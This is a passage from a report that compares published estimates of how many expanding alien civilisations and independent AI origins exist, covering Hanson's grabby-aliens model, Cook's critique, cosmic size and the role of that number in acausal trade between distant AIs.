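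We would also see an empty sky if nobody were there. The inference that civilisations expand at high speed depends on already believing, because of our early date, that expanding civilisations are common, so it isn't separate evidence that they exist.

The team estimates how such civilisations would be spaced by scattering possible starting points at random through space and time, with more at later dates. Working forward from the earliest, it deletes every starting point that another civilisation would already have reached. Halving the expansion speed halves the average distance between the survivors, so eight times as many fit into the same volume.

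### What the model predicts

The project's press release on Grabby Aliens (2021) estimates about one expanding civilisation per million galaxies. In the paper, Hanson and colleagues estimate that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that together they already hold 40–50% of the universe. They also estimate that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to two billion years. If the power is six and civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the middle half of the estimates for a meeting runs from 490 million to 2.2 billion years. If the power is 12 and they expand at three quarters of the speed of light, it runs from 190 million to 880 million years.

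The team's galaxy density implies about 840 billion galaxies in the observable universe, roughly twice Ord's figure. At one expanding civilisation per million galaxies, a volume of that size would contain about 800,000 civilisations. The range for galaxies per civilisation gives between 28,000 and eight million.

These figures leave out quiet civilisations, which may be far more numerous. The paper uses R for the number of quiet civilisations per expanding one and asks how large R must be before we should expect even one quiet civilisation in various places. With a power of six, the answers are:

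| Where we would expect one quiet civilisation | Ratio R needed |
|---|---|
| Anywhere, active at a time whose light is reaching us now | over 1,000 |
| In our galaxy, at any time up to now | over 10,000 |
| In our galaxy, active now | over 10 million |

The first and last rows assume that quiet civilisations last a million years. All three rows assume expansion at close to the speed of light. At half that speed, the ratios needed are four to eight times lower.

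If humanity is typical, its chance of starting an expanding civilisation is one in R. People who think we have a good chance should therefore expect few neighbours. When one author polled his Twitter followers on humanity's prospects, their median answer corresponded to an R of about 2.5.

The number of alien AIs depends heavily on R, the ratio of technological species to expanding civilisations. With 800,000 expanding civilisations per observable universe, an R of 2.5 implies two million technological species and an R of 10,000 implies eight billion. We cannot estimate R from our early date.

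The astronomer Avi Loeb took the paper to mean that humanity's chance of expanding is below one in 10,000. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson replies that this reverses the argument. For our galaxy to have had another civilisation, there would need to be about 10,000 non-expanding civilisations for every expanding one. If our galaxy has never had another, the ratio is probably lower and our chance of expanding could be high.

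### Cook's wider model

Tristan Cook's 2022 study for the Center on Long-Term Risk keeps the number of hard steps and the expansion speed but replaces the single birth rate with six parameters for how civilisations arise.

| Parameter | Range assumed before the evidence |
|---|---|
| Number of hard steps | 0 to 20, with three versions of the prior |
| Expected wait for each hard step | 1 billion to 10²⁹ years, log-uniform |
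| Total time taken by easier steps | 0.1 to 4.5 billion years, log-uniform |
| Chance of passing every try-once step | up to 1, with a median of about 4% |
| Longest habitable lifetime | 5 billion to 20 trillion years, with a median of about 8 billion |
| Habitability of the early universe, compared with now | 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.99, log-uniform |
| Share of technological species that expand | 1% to 100%, with a median of about half |
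| Expansion speed | 1% to 100% of the speed of light, with a median of half |

The three versions of the prior, "bullish", "balanced" and "bearish", have medians of zero, one and three hard steps. The balanced version, which Cook chose to resemble the estimate by Sandberg and colleagues, gives about a 50% chance that an average of fewer than one technological species appears per observable universe.

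To work out how much room is left for species like ours, Cook uses a formula from Olson for the fraction of space that is still unoccupied at time t:

g(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ f × α(b) × V(b, t) db)

Here α(b) is the rate at which technological species would appear at time b if none blocked another, f is the share that expand, and V(b, t) is the fraction of the observable universe's volume that a civilisation starting at b could fill by t. The integral is the average number of expanding civilisations that could have reached a given point. The share of space that is still empty is 78% if the integral is 0.25 and less than 1% if it is 5.

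In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson worries that this formula treats alien territories as independent when they block one another. This blocking shouldn't affect the unoccupied fraction. A civilisation that starts inside another's territory and spreads at the same speed can never overtake the older border, so counting it adds no occupied space. Blocking does affect how large each civilisation becomes, which Cook approximates separately.

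Cook then applies the theories from the previous section to our date, the past and future habitability of Earth, and the absence of visible expanding civilisations. The table gives the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe. For ADT, which leaves probabilities unadjusted, it instead gives the weight to put on that possibility when acting.

| Approach | Bullish prior | Balanced prior | Bearish prior |
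|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| ADT, valuing total good | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SSA, young civilisations only | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, also counting observers in expanding civilisations | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| ADT, valuing average good | 70% | 89% | 94% |

On SIA, expanding civilisations are almost certain to exist in our future light cone, the part of the universe we can affect. On SSA with young civilisations as the reference class, the balanced prior gives about an 85% chance that none exist there. The choice of anthropic theory affects this result far more than the choice among the three priors.

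Under SIA, our early date isn't a puzzle, because only species in our situation count, however many others appear trillions of years from now.

Cook describes two sample worlds in detail. One gave our observations the highest likelihood out of a million random draws. Someone who uses anthropic decision theory (ADT) and wants the largest total good would act as if they lived in the other.

| | Best fit to our observations | Most important for total good |
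|---|---|---|
| Hard steps | 5, averaging 75 billion years each | 8, averaging 23 billion years each |
| Share of technological species that expand | 2.5% | 90% |
| Expansion speed, as a share of light speed | 80% | 85% |
| Expanding civilisations per observable universe | 7,000 | 150 |
| Technological species per observable universe | 280,000 | 170 |
| Share of our future light cone that Earth's descendants would hold | 0.1% | 31% |
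| Median time until one is visible from Earth | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |

The number of technological species is the number of expanding civilisations divided by the share of technological species that expand. The two worlds differ by a factor of about 50 in expanding civilisations but about 1,700 in technological species, and so perhaps in AIs. The second world has fewer rivals because this way of choosing gives more weight to worlds where Earth's descendants would control more space.

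The best-fitting world is the same under SSA and SIA. SSA still makes it likely that we are alone, because the many worlds in which we are alone are together more probable than that one.

### Why the two analyses disagree

Hanson's team in effect uses SSA with young civilisations as the reference class. Cook does the same in one of his calculations but reaches the opposite conclusion, mainly because he starts with different assumptions about long-lived planets.

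Suppose there were several hard steps, and you start with a 20% chance that expanding civilisations are common enough to set a deadline and an independent 50% chance that long-lived planets are habitable. Our date practically rules out only one combination, habitable long-lived planets with no deadline, which had a probability of 40%. If the date fits the other three combinations equally well, the chance of a deadline rises from 20% to 33%. If you had instead started with a 10% chance that long-lived planets are habitable, it would rise only to 22%, while starting with 90% would raise it to 71%, and 99% would raise it to 96%.

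Cook also thinks that Hanson's argument switches reference classes. Estimates of three or more hard steps come from comparing Earth with planets that are habitable for about as long. We are not especially early among those planets, since nearly all of them will be gone within about 50 billion years. Our date is surprising only when compared with those of all technological species, including those on long-lived planets. But Cook argues that, in this larger class, finding ourselves on a short-lived planet is itself evidence against combining many hard steps with long planetary lifetimes.

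Hanson replies in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that Cook has restated the puzzle. Without a deadline, we must conclude either that there were few hard steps or that planets don't stay habitable for long. The question is whether a deadline removes the need to choose.

He separates two reasons why living on a short-lived planet favours a low value of L_max. The weaker reason is that a low L_max means fewer planets in total, so planets like ours make up a larger share. Reducing L_max by a factor of 100 raises that share tenfold. The stronger reason is the power law. With two hard steps, a planet that lasts 4,000 times as long is 16 million times as likely to produce a technological species. (Hanson's post gives eight million, but 4,000 squared is 16 million.) A deadline cancels the stronger effect because it comes before long-lived planets can benefit from their extra time.

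Hanson also objects to Cook's priors. Cook's balanced prior gives a 50% probability to there being at most one hard step, and his median for the longest habitable lifetime is about ten billion years, whereas Hanson puts the median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion years. Cook's priors make it easy to explain our early date without aliens.

Cook tried priors that gave more weight to long-lived planets. In one, L_max had a median of 500 billion years and a 0.3% chance of being below ten billion. SSA raised that chance to 55% and still gave a 58% chance that we are alone. In another test, every parameter had a uniform or log-uniform prior and L_max was at least 30 billion years. The chance that we are alone was 59%, or 40% if we assume that we are outside alien territory without assuming that we would have noticed it from afar.

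Hanson replies to the first test that worlds with less than one expanding civilisation per observable universe, far too few to set a deadline, have 60% of the remaining probability. That is true, but it doesn't show that those worlds are unlikely. A deadline makes our date unsurprising only if expanding civilisations are common, and a prior that allows extremely long waits for each hard step makes common ones improbable. Our date is therefore weaker evidence for expanding civilisations than Hanson's team claims. It would be much stronger evidence if we learned that planets can stay habitable for hundreds of billions of years.

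### Can red dwarf planets support intelligent life?

Nearly all very long-lived stars are red dwarfs. They are so dim that a planet must orbit close to have liquid water. At that distance, the star's gravity tends to keep one side of the planet always facing it, and flares can expose the surface to radiation and erode the atmosphere. Red dwarfs are also brighter when young, which can boil away oceans, and they give off little of the steady ultraviolet light that may have helped life begin.

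Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems rule out life only if it has to follow a path like Earth's. Many planets seem to be covered by deep oceans, which would protect life from most of these dangers. The team also tried assuming that larger stars are much more suitable for life than small ones, and found that we still looked early. These problems would explain our early date only if they made red dwarf planets almost completely unsuitable.

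The power law explains why. Suppose there were three hard steps and only one red dwarf planet in 1,000 stayed habitable for a trillion years. Life on that planet would be a million times as likely to complete the steps as life on a planet that lasts ten billion years. Even if the other 999 had no chance at all, red dwarf planets would still average 1,000 times the chance of the ten-billion-year planet.

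The James Webb Space Telescope has begun to test whether such planets keep their atmospheres. Its best-known target is TRAPPIST-1, a red dwarf about 40 light years away with seven rocky planets. Results published in 2023 suggested that the innermost planet has no substantial atmosphere and that the second has no thick carbon dioxide atmosphere. The first results for planet e, which is in the habitable zone, came in 2025 and were inconclusive about whether it has an atmosphere, partly because spots on the star produce misleading signals.

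We would expect bare inner planets if red dwarfs strip atmospheres away, but these two receive much more radiation than Earth does. A few airless planets also can't show that almost all planets around red dwarfs lose their atmospheres. Finding an atmosphere on planet e would be more informative, though not decisive, because the earliness puzzle depends on how long planets stay habitable. A planet might keep its air for eight billion years and then lose it, or its interior might cool until volcanoes no longer replenished the air.

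Cook thinks anyone who uses SSA would find it especially valuable to know whether advanced life can arise on long-lived planets. Under SSA, evidence that it can would make expanding civilisations likely, whereas under SIA they are almost certain either way. Ruling out red dwarfs would still leave part of the puzzle, because orange dwarfs, which are slightly smaller than the Sun, last 15 to 30 billion years. That is long enough to make us somewhat early if there were several hard steps.

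### Other objections

Loeb argues that travel near the speed of light would need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson answers that designs for 15% of the speed of light already look promising and that the aliens would be millions of years ahead of us. He adds that he infers the high speed from the empty sky. But if engineers found that nothing could travel faster than 15% of the speed of light, the empty sky would instead be evidence against the existence of visible expanding civilisations.

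David Kipping calls the assumption that civilisations expand at high speed a get-out-of-jail-free card, because no experiment could refute it. Hanson replies that we will learn from engineering studies how fast civilisations can expand, long before we meet one.

The speed estimate also assumes that we would notice alien territory. Ivliev, who expects AI-run civilisations to expand quietly, accepts that the model limits how densely they can occur but rejects its assumption that they are easy to see. Hanson points out that his team considered this case. If territories look only slightly different from empty space, the deadline still explains our early date, but nobody can estimate the speed. Astronomers should then look for faint circular borders in the sky.

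Another objection is that the model samples civilisations rather than people. Even if humanity's date is typical, each of us could be very untypical as an individual, as in Olum's example of galaxy-wide civilisations. *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta, 2023) also uses anthropic reasoning to argue against the hypothesis. *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, a forum post, suggests that most civilisations accidentally create an AI that eliminates sentient life, which would leave most sentient beings in young civilisations. In Cook's calculation, counting observers inside expanding civilisations raises the chance that we are alone only from 85% to 89%, but it also favours the slowest possible expansion, the opposite of Hanson's result.

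Kipping's explanation has no hard steps. He suggests that red dwarf planets don't produce creatures like us, that intelligence is perhaps inevitable on planets like Earth after a few billion years, and that civilisations almost never expand. Hanson repeats his objection that without hard steps our timing would be a coincidence. He also finds it hard to believe that so few civilisations would expand, since colonisation looks feasible and competition would favour those that tried it. He could more easily accept that planets like Earth are extremely rare or that early life nearly always fails to develop further.

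If one Earth-like planet in 1,000 produced a technological species, the observable universe would have around 10¹⁶ such species. If expanding civilisations travelled at 80% of the speed of light, the limit on arrivals from other galaxies would allow no more than about one in six trillion of these species to expand. Even if only one species in 10,000 left a lasting AI, there would be a trillion independent AI origins, nearly all of them quiet.

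## Published estimates on one scale, and the step to the whole universe

An estimate of a trillion quiet AIs and one of a thousand expanding civilisations could both be correct for the same universe, because they count different things. This section therefore compares published estimates in a common unit, the number of independent origins in a volume the size of the observable universe.

### Four kinds of model

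Some models give every planet the same fixed chance of producing a civilisation, while others let the chance grow with the time a planet stays habitable. In some models, civilisations also spread and take up the space where others would have arisen.

| | Civilisations stay put | Civilisations spread and block others |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance per planet | Sandberg and colleagues; Baak and Snoek | *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) |
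| Chance grows with time | Kipping; Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Hanson and colleagues; Center on Long-Term Risk |

Finnveden estimates that 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ of Earth-like planets yield an expanding civilisation, after applying SIA and accounting for the absence of settlers.

Models also differ in their theory of observer selection, even when their authors don't mention one. Sandberg and colleagues update only on the Fermi observation. If the universe is large enough to contain someone like us however rarely life arises, this is equivalent to using SSA with the narrowest possible reference class, observers with exactly our evidence.

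### Converting the figures

Sandberg and colleagues estimate the number of detectable civilisations now in the Milky Way, with a median of 0.32. The observable universe has about 67 billion times as many stars, so scaling by stars gives 2 × 10¹⁰. Multiplying by two trillion galaxies instead would give a figure 30 times higher, but most of those galaxies are much smaller than ours.

That is still a count of civilisations detectable now. Without the factors for lifetime and detectability, the same model gives a median of about 10¹⁸ technological species that have ever arisen, tens of millions of times as many. If every civilisation were detectable for a million years and one species in ten became detectable, the increase would be only 100,000-fold. The median rises more than that because the model puts about half the probability on life starting almost everywhere. The median sits at the bottom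 edge of that half, and removing two very uncertain factors raises that edge.

Finnveden estimates the fraction of Earth-like planets that would produce an expanding civilisation, so converting this to a count requires the number of such planets. The study's planet-formation curve implies about 4 × 10¹⁹ in the observable universe, which turns the median into about 1,600 expanding civilisations. (The earlier figure of 390 used 10¹⁹ planets.) Some of these civilisations would never arise, because others would reach their planets first.

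Hanson and colleagues estimate how many galaxies each expanding civilisation will eventually hold. Combined with their own galaxy density, this implies 28,000 to eight million civilisations. Using Ord's count of 400 billion galaxies instead would halve both ends of the range.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives most of its results per observable universe, so they need no conversion. One exception is its finding that someone who uses anthropic decision theory (ADT) and values total good should act as if there are about 40 expanding civilisations per affectable universe. The affectable universe has about 4.5% of the observable universe's volume, so this is equivalent to about 890 per observable universe.

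The same study mixes up these units in one comparison. Cook calls his balanced prior more conservative than the one from Sandberg and colleagues, and compares his median of about one species in the observable universe with their median of 0.3 in the galaxy. On the common scale, their median is ten orders of magnitude above his, even though theirs excludes civilisations that have died out. The two priors are much closer in the probability they give to an empty observable universe, which is probably the more important comparison.

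At the optimistic end, Quartz's *There have probably been trillions of alien civilizations* assumed one technological species per 10 billion habitable planets, a rate Frank had called highly pessimistic. It multiplied that rate by Frank and Sullivan's planet counts to get 420 billion species in the history of the observable universe. If they all arose in the past two billion years and each lasted a million years, about 210 million would exist at once. The astronomer Seth Shostak responded that many people had guessed one species per million habitable planets, which would raise the total to about 4 × 10¹⁵.

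One in 10 billion is not especially pessimistic, because with four difficult transitions, about 80% of the probability in the recalculated priors of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues is below one in a trillion.

| Estimate | What it counts | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz | species ever | 4 × 10¹¹ | up to 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Sandberg and colleagues, before the Fermi observation | detectable now | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10¹⁷ |
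| Same model, recalculated | species ever | 10¹⁸ | 10⁻⁴⁴ to 10²¹ |
| Sandberg and colleagues, given no settlers | detectable now | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻⁷¹ to 10 |
| Same model, recalculated | species ever | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶⁵ to 10⁷ |
| Finnveden, without SIA | expanding only | 10⁻⁸⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴⁹ to 10⁻²⁹ |
| Finnveden, with SIA | expanding only | 1,600 | 240 to 5,300 |
| Hanson and colleagues | expanding only | 800,000 | 28,000 to 8 million |
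| Cook, SIA | expanding only | 7,000 in the best-fitting world | under 0.1% chance that we are alone |
| Cook, ADT and total good | expanding only | 890 | 0.2% weight on being alone |
| Cook, SSA with young civilisations | all species | below 1 | 85% chance that we are alone |
| Cook, ADT and average good | all species | below 1 | 89% weight on being alone |
| Baak and Snoek | communicating now, including humanity | none given | above 0.051 |

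The ranges for Finnveden and for Sandberg and colleagues cover the middle 80% of the probability. These ranges, the recalculated medians, and the median for Finnveden without SIA are approximate calculations from the published inputs. The figures for Cook use the balanced prior.

None of the rows is a direct count of AIs. If the AI factor lies between 0.0001 and 1, multiplying the species counts by it would lower them by up to four orders of magnitude. The rows for expanding civilisations exclude every AI that does not expand.

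Baak and Snoek's limit provides little evidence about aliens, because humanity alone satisfies it. They calculate that if the expected total is 0.051, the chance of a second civilisation is only 2.5%.

Quartz's total of 420 billion species can be correct only if expansion is extremely rare. If civilisations expand at 80% of the speed of light, the absence of settlers limits their number to about 7,000 per observable universe, so no more than one in 60 million species could have expanded.

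### Where the spread comes from

Central values in the table span more than 100 orders of magnitude, from 10⁻⁸⁶ to 10¹⁸. The table below shows how much individual choices change an estimate. Its first four rows use Finnveden's model after accounting for the absence of settlers.

| Choice | Options compared | Shift in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for life, without SIA | centred on one origin per 10¹⁰⁰ planets, or one per planet | 60 |
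| Prior for life, with SIA | the same | 0.01 |
| Observer selection, pessimistic prior for life | without SIA, or with it | 90 |
| Observer selection, optimistic prior for life | the same | 29 |
| Period counted | now, or ever | 3 for Quartz, 8 for Sandberg and colleagues |
| Kind of civilisation | expanding only, or all | 0 to 4 in Finnveden's model |
| Volume | galaxy, or observable universe | 11 |
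| Volume | affectable universe, or observable universe | 1.3 |

We can't give each cause a fixed share of the spread, because the effect of the prior depends on the theory of observer selection. With SIA, the prior hardly matters, as long as it gives some probability to life being fairly common.

Definitions and volumes matter much less than the prior or the theory of observer selection, but they are the easiest differences to remove.

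The estimates that favour expanding civilisations agree surprisingly well. The ranges from Finnveden with SIA and from Hanson and colleagues together run from 240 to eight million, and both of Cook's central values for expanding civilisations fall inside them. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because all these models use the empty sky as an upper limit, and in each, something pushes the estimate up towards that limit. For Finnveden it is the number of observers like us, and for Hanson and colleagues it is our early date.

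### How large space is

There is no sign that space ends at the edge of the observable universe, but the region we can observe will never grow beyond about 2.5 times its present volume, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, citing Ord.

The best evidence about the size of the rest of the universe comes from the curvature of space. In flat space, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. If they add up to more, space is closed, so it curves back on itself and has a finite volume, much as the surface of the Earth has a finite area. The less a closed universe curves, the larger it is.

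Cosmologists measure curvature with a number, Ω_K, which is zero for flat space and negative for closed space. The radius of curvature R and the total volume of the simplest closed universe are

R = 14.4 billion light years / √|Ω_K|

volume = 2π²R³

In 2018, the Planck satellite team combined its map of the oldest light in the universe with galaxy surveys and found Ω_K to be 0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is consistent with flat space. The value two standard deviations towards the closed side is about −0.003, which gives a radius of curvature of about 260 billion light years. A closed universe would then have at least 800 times the volume of the observable part.

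This minimum depends on which data we trust. Without the galaxy surveys and some of the Planck satellite's own data, the remaining Planck results mildly favoured a closed universe with Ω_K near −0.044. Such a universe would be only about 15 times as large as the part we can see. The eightfold minimum cited in *Exceeding Expectations* corresponds to an Ω_K of about −0.07, so it is a very cautious bound.

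Even perfect flatness would not prove that space is infinite. A flat universe can be finite if it connects back to itself, like a video game in which a character who leaves the right side of the screen reappears on the left. A small universe of this kind would produce repeated patterns in the oldest light. Astronomers have looked for these patterns and have not found them, but a larger universe of this kind would not produce them.

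Curvature measurements give only a minimum size for the universe. Estimates of its actual size rely on inflation, a theory in which space expanded enormously in the first fraction of a second. Inflation would explain why space looks so flat, because stretching a curved surface makes any small patch look flatter.

Cosmologists measure inflation in e-folds, each of which multiplies lengths by about 2.7 and volumes by about 20. About 60 e-folds are enough to explain the smoothness of the observable universe, but there is no known reason for inflation to have stopped there. Ten more would give the smooth region about 10¹³ times the volume of the observable universe. Sixty more would give it about 10⁷⁸ times that volume, enough to contain the 10¹⁰⁰ stars that Totani considers. In some versions of the theory, known as eternal inflation, inflation always continues somewhere and produces an infinite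 volume.

Nobody knows how long inflation lasted, and the theory is not confirmed. All of space could therefore contain tens or hundreds of volumes the size of the observable universe, vastly more, or infinitely many.

### A worked example

If independent AI origins averaged 10⁻¹⁰ per observable universe, there would almost certainly be no alien AIs in the region we can see. The expected number in all space would be that average multiplied by the number of observable-universe volumes space contains.

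The last column of the table below gives the chance that the expected number of technological species in all of space is below one. It uses the distributions from Sandberg and colleagues, before any update, instead of an assumed density.

| Volume of all space, in observable universes | Basis | Expected AI origins at a density of 10⁻¹⁰ | Chance that fewer than one species is expected |
|---|---|---|---|
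| 8 | cautious curvature bound | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 34% |
| 800 | Planck with galaxy surveys | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 32% |
| 10¹³ | 10 extra e-folds | 1,000 | 26% |
| 10⁷⁸ | 60 extra e-folds | 10⁶⁸ | 3% |
| 10¹³⁰ | 100 extra e-folds | 10¹²⁰ | 0.1% |
| Infinite | eternal inflation, or an endless flat space | infinite | 0 |

At this density, a sphere would need a radius of about 100 trillion light years to contain one expected origin. That is more than 2,000 times the radius of the observable universe. A universe with 60 extra e-folds is so much larger still that it could contain 10⁶⁸ other AIs even if there are none in the part we will ever observe.

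However, even a very large universe may contain no other civilisations. At Finnveden's median density without SIA, about 10⁻⁸⁶, a universe of 10⁷⁸ observable volumes would have only a one in 100 million chance of containing an expanding civilisation. To tell whether the universe is large enough to make up for such rarity, we would need at least rough estimates of both its size and the density of civilisations, and each is uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude.

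### Counting in an infinite universe

If space is infinite and broadly the same everywhere, any density above zero gives an infinite total. Technological species are possible, because we are one, and conditions like those on the early Earth must recur in such a universe, so the density of technological species can't be zero. The same is true of lasting AIs if physics allows them.

The recurrence would include exact duplicates. In a calculation cited by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tegmark estimates that an identical copy of you lives about 10 to the power 10²⁹ metres away, and that an identical copy of the whole region out to roughly the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light is about 10 to the power 10¹¹⁵ metres away. By comparison, a universe of 10⁷⁸ observable volumes is about 10⁵³ metres across. AIs built by our duplicates would still count as originating independently,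 because life on the duplicate Earth began separately.

We can't infer how rare AIs are from an infinite total. Suppose that one infinite universe has a million AI origins in every observable-universe volume and another has one in every 10¹⁰⁰ such volumes. We could number the origins in each universe outwards from some chosen point and pair those with the same number. Every origin would have a partner, so in this sense the totals are equal, even though the densities differ by a factor of 10¹⁰⁶.

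We can still use the density to estimate how far away the nearest origin is and what share of volumes the size of our observable universe contain at least one. If origins are scattered independently, that share is practically 100% in the first universe and one in 10¹⁰⁰ in the second.

We can still define the share of AIs that arose on planets like Earth, or the share that expand, by counting inside a large sphere and letting the sphere grow. If space is uniform on large scales, the share approaches the same value wherever we put the centre.

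The order of counting matters, though. If we count upwards, half of all whole numbers are even. If we list two odd numbers for every even one, we still reach every number eventually, but only about a third of the numbers listed by any large stopping point are even. In uniform space, the natural choice is to count within a growing sphere. Eternal inflation has no obvious choice, because it keeps producing new regions at different times, and different cutoffs can give different proportions. Cosmologists call this the measure problem, and they haven't agreed on a solution.

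## How the number of AIs enters acausal trade

Two AIs could be in galaxies so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. Each cares about what happens in both galaxies. Each can use its spare matter for its own goals, which is worth 1 to itself, or for the other AI's goals, which is worth 3 to the other. Helping might be worth more because each AI has already done most of what it wants in its own galaxy, while nothing there yet serves the other's goals.

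| | Second AI helps | Second AI doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| First AI helps | 3 each | 0 for the first, 4 for the second |
| First AI doesn't help | 4 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each AI gets 1 more by not helping, whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if neither does. Traders on Earth get around this problem with contracts, reputations and the threat of retaliation, but none of these works when nothing can travel between the two AIs.

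Now suppose the two AIs run identical code and have identical information, as in the opening example of *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023). They will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each. Each AI can reason that if it helps, the other is helping too. Acting on that reasoning is the simplest form of acausal trade.

### What different decision theories recommend

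An AI that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action would cause. Helping another AI causes nothing good for the helper, so it keeps its matter for itself, even when the other AI is an exact copy. If it followed evidential decision theory, it would also consider what its action is evidence of. Helping is evidence that the copy is helping too, so it would help.

The two AIs don't have to be exact copies. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, shows that an evidential agent should help a similar agent when

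benefit to the other > cost to self / [P(other helps if I help) − P(other helps if I don't)]

The difference in square brackets measures how strongly my choice is evidence about the other agent's choice. If each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and help has to be worth at least 1.67 times what the helper gives up. In the example above, where it is worth three times what the helper gives up, the AIs need to make the same choice more than two thirds of the time.

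An evidential agent stops cooperating once it knows what the other agent will do, because its own choice then gives it no new evidence about the other's. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who can predict how people will play such a game and tells each player what the others will probably choose. All the players then have a reason to be selfish, and they end up poorer than if the postal worker had kept quiet.

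Updateless decision theory avoids this problem. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it received its information. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails. For the same reason, updateless AIs could keep cooperating after learning a lot about each other.

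Many philosophers reject this. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for these theories, and about 20% gave the evidential answer. A causal agent can still do a little acausal trade. If it expects someone to copy it tomorrow, it can commit today to cooperating with the copies, because it will cause them to inherit the commitment. The commitment doesn't extend to aliens, because they don't inherit it.

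### Predicting a partner or resembling one

AIs that are not alike might still trade by predicting each other. Each could have a detailed model of the other, perhaps its source code, and adopt the policy of helping if and only if the other helps. But this is circular, because the first AI has to predict the second, whose choice depends on its prediction of the first. Oesterheld writes that Barasz and colleagues showed in 2014 that programs with access to each other's code can sometimes cooperate despite this circularity.

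Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies on agents reasoning similarly instead of having detailed models of each other. An agent helps distant agents because its decision to do so is evidence that others who reason the same way are also helping. The agents it helps don't have to be the ones who help it. A powerful AI might help weak ones that can do nothing in return, because its decision is evidence that AIs more powerful than itself are doing the same.

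Treutlein thinks that trade by mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AIs, whereas humans might be capable of ECL. But he sees no sharp line between the two. To work out what my decision reveals about a similar but not identical agent, I have to consider what that agent infers from its own decision, which depends in turn on agents like me. This is a weaker form of the circularity in mutual simulation. In a comment that Treutlein quotes, Max Daniel links this problem to his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk has done some of the research on ECL, but its *Overview* of that research says the subject is not currently one of the organisation's priorities.

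### Partners beyond the horizon

Neither kind of trade needs a signal, so the relevant count includes AIs anywhere in the universe. Even if we are alone in the observable universe, there may be partners beyond it.

The count also includes past and future AIs. An AI that stopped running five billion years ago, or one that will not exist for another ten billion, could face the same decision as an AI today and reason about it the same way.

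Oesterheld also includes the parallel branches of reality in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. AIs in branches that split from ours after life began on Earth could be trading partners, but they would share our origin, so they don't count as independently originating.

### A threshold for the number of agents

The following model is this report's own. There are N agents, including me, and cooperating costs me c. My cooperating raises the probability that each other agent cooperates by ρ, in the sense that it is evidence about what they do. If each cooperator's act is worth b to me, I should cooperate when

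ρ(N − 1)b > c

With two agents, this is the condition given earlier for similar agents. If ρ is 0.01 and b is half of c, N has to be above 201. With 100 agents, cooperating would be a mistake, because I could expect only about one extra cooperator, whose cooperation would return half of what I gave up. With a million agents, I could expect to get back 5,000 times what I gave up.

A large number of agents can therefore make up for weak evidence. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents make decisions unrelated to ours, and that our cooperating makes each of the remaining 0.01% 1% more likely to cooperate. Averaged over all agents, ρ is then one in a million. If b is still half of c, the threshold is about two million agents.

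The result is different if one act can't benefit everyone. Suppose each cooperator has a fixed benefit B to give and divides it equally among the N − 1 others. Each act is then worth B/(N − 1) to me, and the condition becomes

ρ(N − 1) × B/(N − 1) > c, which simplifies to ρB > c

The number of agents, N, cancels out because doubling it roughly doubles the number of gifts but halves my share of each. If ρ is 0.01, B has to be more than 100 times c, whether there are ten agents or 10¹⁰⁰.

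Which condition applies depends on the good that the agents provide:

| What a cooperating AI does | Who benefits | Effect of a larger N |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids creating minds that suffer, when nearly all the others object to suffering anywhere | every AI that objects | strengthens the case for cooperating |
| Uses steel to make what one other AI wants | one AI | none |
| Proves a theorem that many AIs want someone, somewhere, to have proved | all of them, but only the first time | makes each extra attempt less useful |

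Oesterheld imagines two rulers with a hundred tons of steel each. One wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples. Every ton a ruler spends on the other's goal is a ton lost to their own, so they have no reason to trade. They would have a reason only if the steel were more useful to the recipient than to the giver.

To produce goods like the theorem, the agents also have to divide up the work without communicating. In one of Oesterheld's games, 20 players win a prize only if exactly five of them send a telegram. The best they can do is for each to send one with probability 5/20, which succeeds about 20% of the time. To choose the right probability, they have to know how many players there are. If they all thought there were 40 players, each would use 5/40, and they would succeed only about 6% of the time.

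### Why the number often cancels

Oesterheld's main calculation doesn't depend on the number of agents. He supposes that n agents always make the same choice. Each can produce a benefit b_u for its own values, or a benefit b_other for each of k agents chosen at random. If they all help, each agent can expect to be chosen n × k/n = k times, so helping is better when

k × b_other > b_u

This is the divided-benefit case with ρ = 1, because the number of others each agent helps doesn't grow with n.

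He also describes a game, adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which k does grow. Each of 20 players either gives every other player $2 or takes $5. Each receives $38 if they all give and $5 if they all take. Among players who always make the same choice as each other, giving is better with four players, who would receive $6 each, but not with three, who would receive $4 each.

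The argument that a vast number of agents makes up for weak evidence works if each act benefits a fixed share of all agents, but not if each act benefits only one.

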